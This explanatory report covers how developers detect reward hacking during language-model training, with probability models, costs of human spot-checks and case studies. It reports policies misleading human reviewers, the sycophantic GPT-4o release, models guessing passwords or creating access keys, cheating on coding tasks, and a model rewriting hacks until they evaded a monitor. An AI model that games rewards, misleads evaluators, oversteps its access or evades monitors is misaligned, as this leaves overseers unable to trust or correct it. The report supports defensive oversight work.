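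The Auditor is somewhere in between. Beigi and colleagues argue that it can withstand ordinary policy training because it has already faced a model trained to evade it. Their results support this for the runs they tried. But the Auditor stays frozen while the policy keeps changing, and a longer run could turn up exploits that the Hacker did not find, just as test takers found templates that Pearson's detector missed.

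*SimHack* (2026), a study of 325 training runs on coding tasks, found that when hacking began depended on the training recipe and chance as well as the starting model's tendency to hack. An alarm should therefore operate throughout the run. The study's simulator predicted the onset of hacking more accurately than five real runs of the same recipe did. Using the simulator to order the prompts and find risky ones delayed hacking by 96.6%, without adding a detector to the reward.

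Developers can run another detector at the end of training, when the policy can no longer adapt to it. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compare a finished policy's responses with the starting model's, reconstruct a reward that would explain the difference, and look for features of that reward that are unusually active in hacked responses. Their method detected hacking with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward. However, it needs about 100 to 500 known examples of the hacking, so somebody has to find the problem first.

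## How much can human spot-checks catch, and what do they cost?

In a spot-check, reviewers read a sample of the policy's responses that the reward model has already scored and look for ones that don't deserve their rewards. They can find a new exploit this way without any detector. Texas does much the same when it sends a random tenth of students' answers to human readers. How much a developer learns from spot-checks depends mostly on how rare the exploits are and how often reviewers recognise them.

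### The chance of finding an exploit

Suppose a share q of responses are exploits, and a reviewer who reads one recognises it with probability d. Each random reading then finds an exploit with probability qd, so the chance that n readings find at least one is

1 − (1 − qd)ⁿ

| Share of exploits (q) | Chance of recognising one (d) | Chance that 300 readings find one | Readings for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
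| 1% | 0.8 | 91% | about 370 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 59% | about 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 21% | about 3,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 9% | about 10,000 |

Looking for exploits of a given frequency does not get more expensive as training runs grow, because the formula does not depend on the size of the run. Reading 300 random responses is as informative for a run with 100 million responses as for one with 100,000.

If reviewers find no exploits in 300 readings, exploits could still be fairly common. They could make up 1.2% of responses if reviewers recognise 80% of the exploits they read, or 3.3% if reviewers recognise 30%. In either case, reviewers would find none in 300 readings about one time in twenty.

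The timing of spot-checks also matters. An exploit that appears in 10% of responses during the last tenth of training appears in only 1% of responses over the whole run. If reviewers spread 300 readings evenly over the run, they can find the exploit only in the last 30. They have about a 92% chance of catching it in those 30 when d is 0.8, but by then the run is nearly over. Developers therefore have to keep reading throughout training, because a few hundred early readings cannot reveal exploits that the policy has yet to learn.

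Reviewers can find rare exploits much faster if they start with the highest rewards. Suppose exploits make up 0.1% of all responses, but half of them are among the 1% of responses with the highest rewards. Exploits are then 5% of that group. When d is 0.8, reviewers need 75 readings from the group for a 95% chance of finding an exploit, compared with 3,700 random readings. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used this approach. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of one of its 2026 system cards, reports that people checked every evaluation trial with the maximum score. Developers still need some random readings, because reading only the top scores does not show how common exploits are and misses overrated responses with middling rewards.

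### What developers can do with a finding

The simplest response to an exploit is to stop the run, return to an earlier copy of the policy and fix the reward before continuing. The fix may involve adding the reviewers' judgements to the reward model's training data, but random readings produce few useful examples. With q at 1% and d at 0.8, reviewers find two or three exploits on average in 300 readings. They would probably have to search for more exploits of the same kind before retraining was worthwhile.

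Developers could also correct the rewards directly, using a standard technique from survey sampling. They audit a random share a of the responses, and to the reward of each audited response they add

(human score − machine score) / a

Dividing the correction by the audit rate a lets each audited response represent similar ones that nobody read. Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to a response that a human would score 0.5, and people audit 10% of responses. The reward stays at 2.0 nine times in ten and becomes 2.0 − 1.5/0.1 = −13 one time in ten. The average is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × (−13) = 0.5, which equals the human score.

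The drawback is noise. The correction adds a variance of

((1 − a) / a) × (human score − machine score)²

With a 10% audit, the first factor is 9, so the standard deviation is three times the gap between the scores, or 4.5 points in the example. With a 1% audit, the factor is 99, the standard deviation is about ten times the gap, and an audited response in the example would get a reward of −148.

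This noise averages out if the policy uses the same exploit often enough. Over 10,000 uses, a 1% audit would typically leave the exploit's average reward about 0.15 points from the human score. Over 100 uses, the typical error would be 1.5 points, as large as the error the audit was meant to correct, and there is a 37% chance that none of the uses would be audited. The correction therefore works best on exploits that are already common.

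A reward of −13 also affects other responses. In the training method that Xu and colleagues used, each response's signal is its average lead over three others, so taking 15 points from one response adds 5 to the signal of each of the others, regardless of quality. Developers could set a minimum reward of −5, but that would raise the exploit's average from 0.5 to 1.3 and bring back about half of the overrating.

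Auditing suspicious responses more often is a better way to reduce the noise. If people read half of the flagged responses and 1% of the rest, and developers divide each correction by its group's audit rate, the variance factor is only 1 for flagged responses. The rewards remain right on average as long as every response has some chance of an audit. This is a good reason to combine random and targeted readings, as Texas does.

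Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes a gentler method used in testing, which it calls adjusting for drift. A new group of readers rescores a representative sample of old responses. If their scores average 0.2 points lower than the original readers' scores, the programme can add 0.2 to every score they give on the new test.

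Developers could adjust rewards separately for each kind of response. If audits showed that the reward model overrated lists by 0.4 points on average, developers could subtract 0.4 from the reward for every list. Adjusting every reward by the same amount would have no effect, because training depends on the differences between rewards. Correcting by category adds far less noise than correcting individual responses, but someone first has to think of lists as a category.

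Either way, "right on average" only means right by the reviewers' standards.

### Who checks the reviewers?

Testing programmes check their readers with seeded essays, which experts have already scored. If a reader's scores are too far from the experts', the programme can retrain or dismiss the reader, or have someone else rescore the essays they scored.

The scoring guide may be at fault, though. In one example from the Center for Assessment, the top score originally required a "thorough and accurate explanation" with details that "clearly" supported the argument. The revised guide asked for the required concept and two supporting details. Changes like this improved agreement between readers by up to 30%. Instructions to preference labellers often have to cover vaguer qualities, such as helpfulness, so making them more concrete may help a lot.

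Developers can adapt the seeded essays by mixing known exploits into the reviewers' work. This also gives them an estimate of d, which the detection formula requires. If reviewers recognise 24 of 30 planted exploits, the estimate is 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.63 to 0.90. The estimate applies only to exploits like the planted ones, and a policy may well learn one that is harder to spot.

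Seeding is harder for ordinary preference comparisons. Annotators disagree so often that many pairs have no answer a developer could fairly use to grade a reviewer. Developers can plant pairs with a clear winner, but those mainly catch careless work.

The number of reviewers who must agree also matters. In *Wrong but Useful* (2026), a study of messages that AI agents send each other, two readers independently judged answers that software had already labeled, without seeing its labels. The researchers reversed a label only if both readers disagreed with it, but they also tested how the results would change if one reader's disagreement were enough.

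Requiring two objections protects correct labels from one reviewer's mistake, but it is a poor way to detect exploits. If two reviewers each recognise half of all exploits and their mistakes are independent, requiring both to object catches only a quarter of exploits, while accepting an objection from either catches three quarters. A developer looking for rare exploits should investigate even a single objection.

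Careful readers can also find out why a machine grader is wrong. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025), two people and an LLM judge scored how safely a model handled harmful requests. The people consistently gave lower scores. The researchers read the judge's written reasoning and found that it sometimes overrated harmful answers written in neutral language and often mistook a second search for a refusal. A developer who knows this can rewrite the judge's instructions, which would be hard if they knew only that its average score was too high.

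### Training that makes reviewers worse

Even well-trained reviewers may get worse at recognising bad responses as the policy gets better at producing them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the second, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it and write their own tests.

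The researchers tried two reward models for the reading questions. One had learned from general preferences between chatbot answers, and the other from human judgements on the same kind of question. These are the results before and after training:

| Task | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
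| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The policies' accuracy hardly improved in any of these tests. With the general reward it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a later analysis of unstable rewards.

If we count wrong answers as exploits, d fell from 0.53 to 0.30 with the general reward. When 1% of responses are exploits, that drop lowers the chance of finding at least one in 300 readings from 80% to 59%. It also makes trends in spot-checks hard to interpret. If reviewers find fewer bad answers each week, the policy could be improving, or it could be learning to give wrong answers that they miss.

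The policies had learned to invent statistics, quote selectively and argue consistently for wrong answers, whereas the original model often contradicted itself. The programming result is especially worrying. Reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. The policy then wrote incorrect programs that also passed unseen tests that reviewers wrote later. Its code also became harder to read, so reviewers depended more on their tests.

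Reviewers used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the policy was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, so laziness does not explain the result. When the researchers instead rewarded correct answers, the policy's mistakes misled people far less often. More time would presumably have helped, since the correct answers to the reading questions came from people with no time limit.

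These models are small and old, and the tasks were difficult for the time allowed, but the problem has shown up elsewhere. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses that evaluators rated perfect to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and misleading half-truths became more common on a shopping benchmark. Wen and colleagues warn that a developer who reads a few examples may be just as easy to mislead as the people in their study.

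### The update that OpenAI released anyway

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company's checks failed to prevent the release.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch, expert testers talked to the model in what staff called "vibe checks". Some said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

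The automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those OpenAI used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI chose to go with these results over the testers' unease and launched the update. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear, and the company began returning users to the earlier version the next day.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared. It partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. The testers judged the model by a different standard, so their opinion deserved more weight than the size of the group suggested.

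The human check in this case found something, but no rule determined what should happen next. On the GRE, a large enough gap between the human and machine scores triggers another reading, even if everyone is happy with the engine. OpenAI later promised something similar, saying it would give spot-checks more weight and block launches over concerns about behaviour even when user trials looked good. A developer could go further and decide before training how many objections will stop a run.

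### Human review of training in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, reports that experts read hundreds of transcripts from various sources for the whole alignment assessment. Models read many more and screened training episodes for reward hacking. Many of these episodes were coding or computer tasks. The reward in such tasks need not come from a model of human preferences, but a reviewer still has to work out whether the policy earned it.

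Relatively early in training, people reading episodes noticed that some computer tasks gave the policy a login screen but no password, and that training favoured attempts that guessed common passwords or created new access keys. Automatic classifiers often can't tell whether such behaviour is reward hacking, because the tasks are complicated.

Finding the problem did not remove it from the model. In a later test on other computer tasks, Mythos 5.1 tried to guess login details every time, as did all of Anthropic's other released models. Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious hacks about 20% of the time. Anthropic audited all its computer-use environments, found that around half rewarded hacking or left openings for it, and removed those from future runs. It had tested new environments before training, but the weaker models it used missed some of the hacks.

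This case suggests spreading readings across environments instead of sampling purely at random. The login tasks were a small fraction of the training mix, so a random sample might contain few of them. But if half the episodes in a faulty environment show the behaviour and d is 0.8, reading five episodes from that environment gives a 92% chance of finding it.

Other exploits are far too rare for random readings to catch reliably. On a large group of coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 judged that about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's training episodes had cheated and earned a reward for it, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. At 0.06%, even with d at 0.8, 500 random readings would have only a 21% chance of finding a case, and a 95% chance would take about 6,200 readings. Attempts to cheat were much easier to find, since the classifier flagged them in 20% or more of episodes on some tasks, though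 whether an attempt is really bad often depends on context.

People therefore depend on models to find rare cheating, and someone has to check those models too. In a counterpart to seeded essays, described in an April 2026 risk assessment, Anthropic gave its training monitor a set of realistic reward hacks. The monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to treat them as a severe problem. One of the hacks it did not reliably detect was a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grading model accepted it. The same kind of answer fooled people in experiments by Wen and colleagues.

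Anthropic then had a model rewrite detectable hacks to make them less obvious. After one attempt, the monitor still caught every hack often enough to meet the detection threshold. When the model could make up to 50 attempts and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it does not train its policies on the monitor's verdicts. The test also shows how quickly the monitor could lose its value if a developer did train on those verdicts.

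Other evidence from 2026 favours keeping some human readers. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the evaluators of that model came largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic's September card reports that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told Claude had written them. In a review of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says its pre-release audits had not indicated such severe misalignment.

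The number of human readings can be very small when models filter first. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's monitoring of model use, about 50 transcripts a week reach researchers for manual review. That workload is manageable, but people who read only the transcripts a model selects cannot find out what it misses. Adding 50 random transcripts a week would give them some chance of finding what was missed, although anything rare would take many weeks to find.

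### What human review would cost

The training run in which Xu and colleagues sent uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge involved about 116,700 comparisons. If people reviewed 28.2% of them, the share of answers that people scored in Texas, they would read about 33,000. At two minutes each, that would take about 1,100 hours.

For pay, the experiments by Wen and colleagues offer a rough guide. They paid $3 for a correct three-minute judgement on the reading task and $1.50 for a wrong one, which comes to between $30 and $60 an hour. These are 2024 rates for freelancers and leave out recruitment, training and management. With one reviewer per comparison, the costs would be:

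| Share reviewed | Comparisons | Hours | Pay | Variance factor for reward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,170 | 39 | $1,200–2,300 | 99 |
| 10% | 11,700 | 390 | $12,000–23,000 | 9 |
| 28.2% | 32,900 | 1,100 | $33,000–66,000 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 116,700 | 3,900 | $117,000–233,000 | 0 |

A second reviewer for every comparison would double these figures. Almost any developer could afford the 1% audit, and its 1,170 readings would have about a 97% chance of finding an exploit that makes up 1% of comparisons, even with d at 0.3. Human review becomes expensive when it is used to correct rewards, because the noise is hard to tolerate unless people read a large share of the responses.

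The delay from human review may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. Each batch in this run had 1,536 comparisons, and reviewing 28.2% of them would take over 14 hours of reading. Fifty people working at once could finish a batch in about 17 minutes, but that would still add 22 hours to the run over 76 batches.

The largest training runs are much bigger than this one. With a thousand times as many comparisons, reviewing 28.2% of them would take 1.1 million hours and cost $33–66 million, while auditing 1% would cost $1.2–2.3 million. Leading developers already pay for human feedback on a similar scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers about a year of exchanges between Anthropic's models and its contractors. Those 133 million chats are four times the 33 million readings in this example, although chatting with a model takes less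 care than judging whether it deserved its reward.

A developer who only wants to detect exploits doesn't face this growth. Finding a cheat as rare as the ones in Mythos 5.1's coding tasks would take about 6,200 readings in a run of any size. If each reading took two minutes, the readers' pay would total $6,000–12,000. But an expert might need half an hour to read the transcript of a long coding task, which would bring the total to 3,100 hours. If the policy had also learned to hide its cheating well enough to lower d from 0.8 to 0.3, finding the cheat would take about 8,300 hours.
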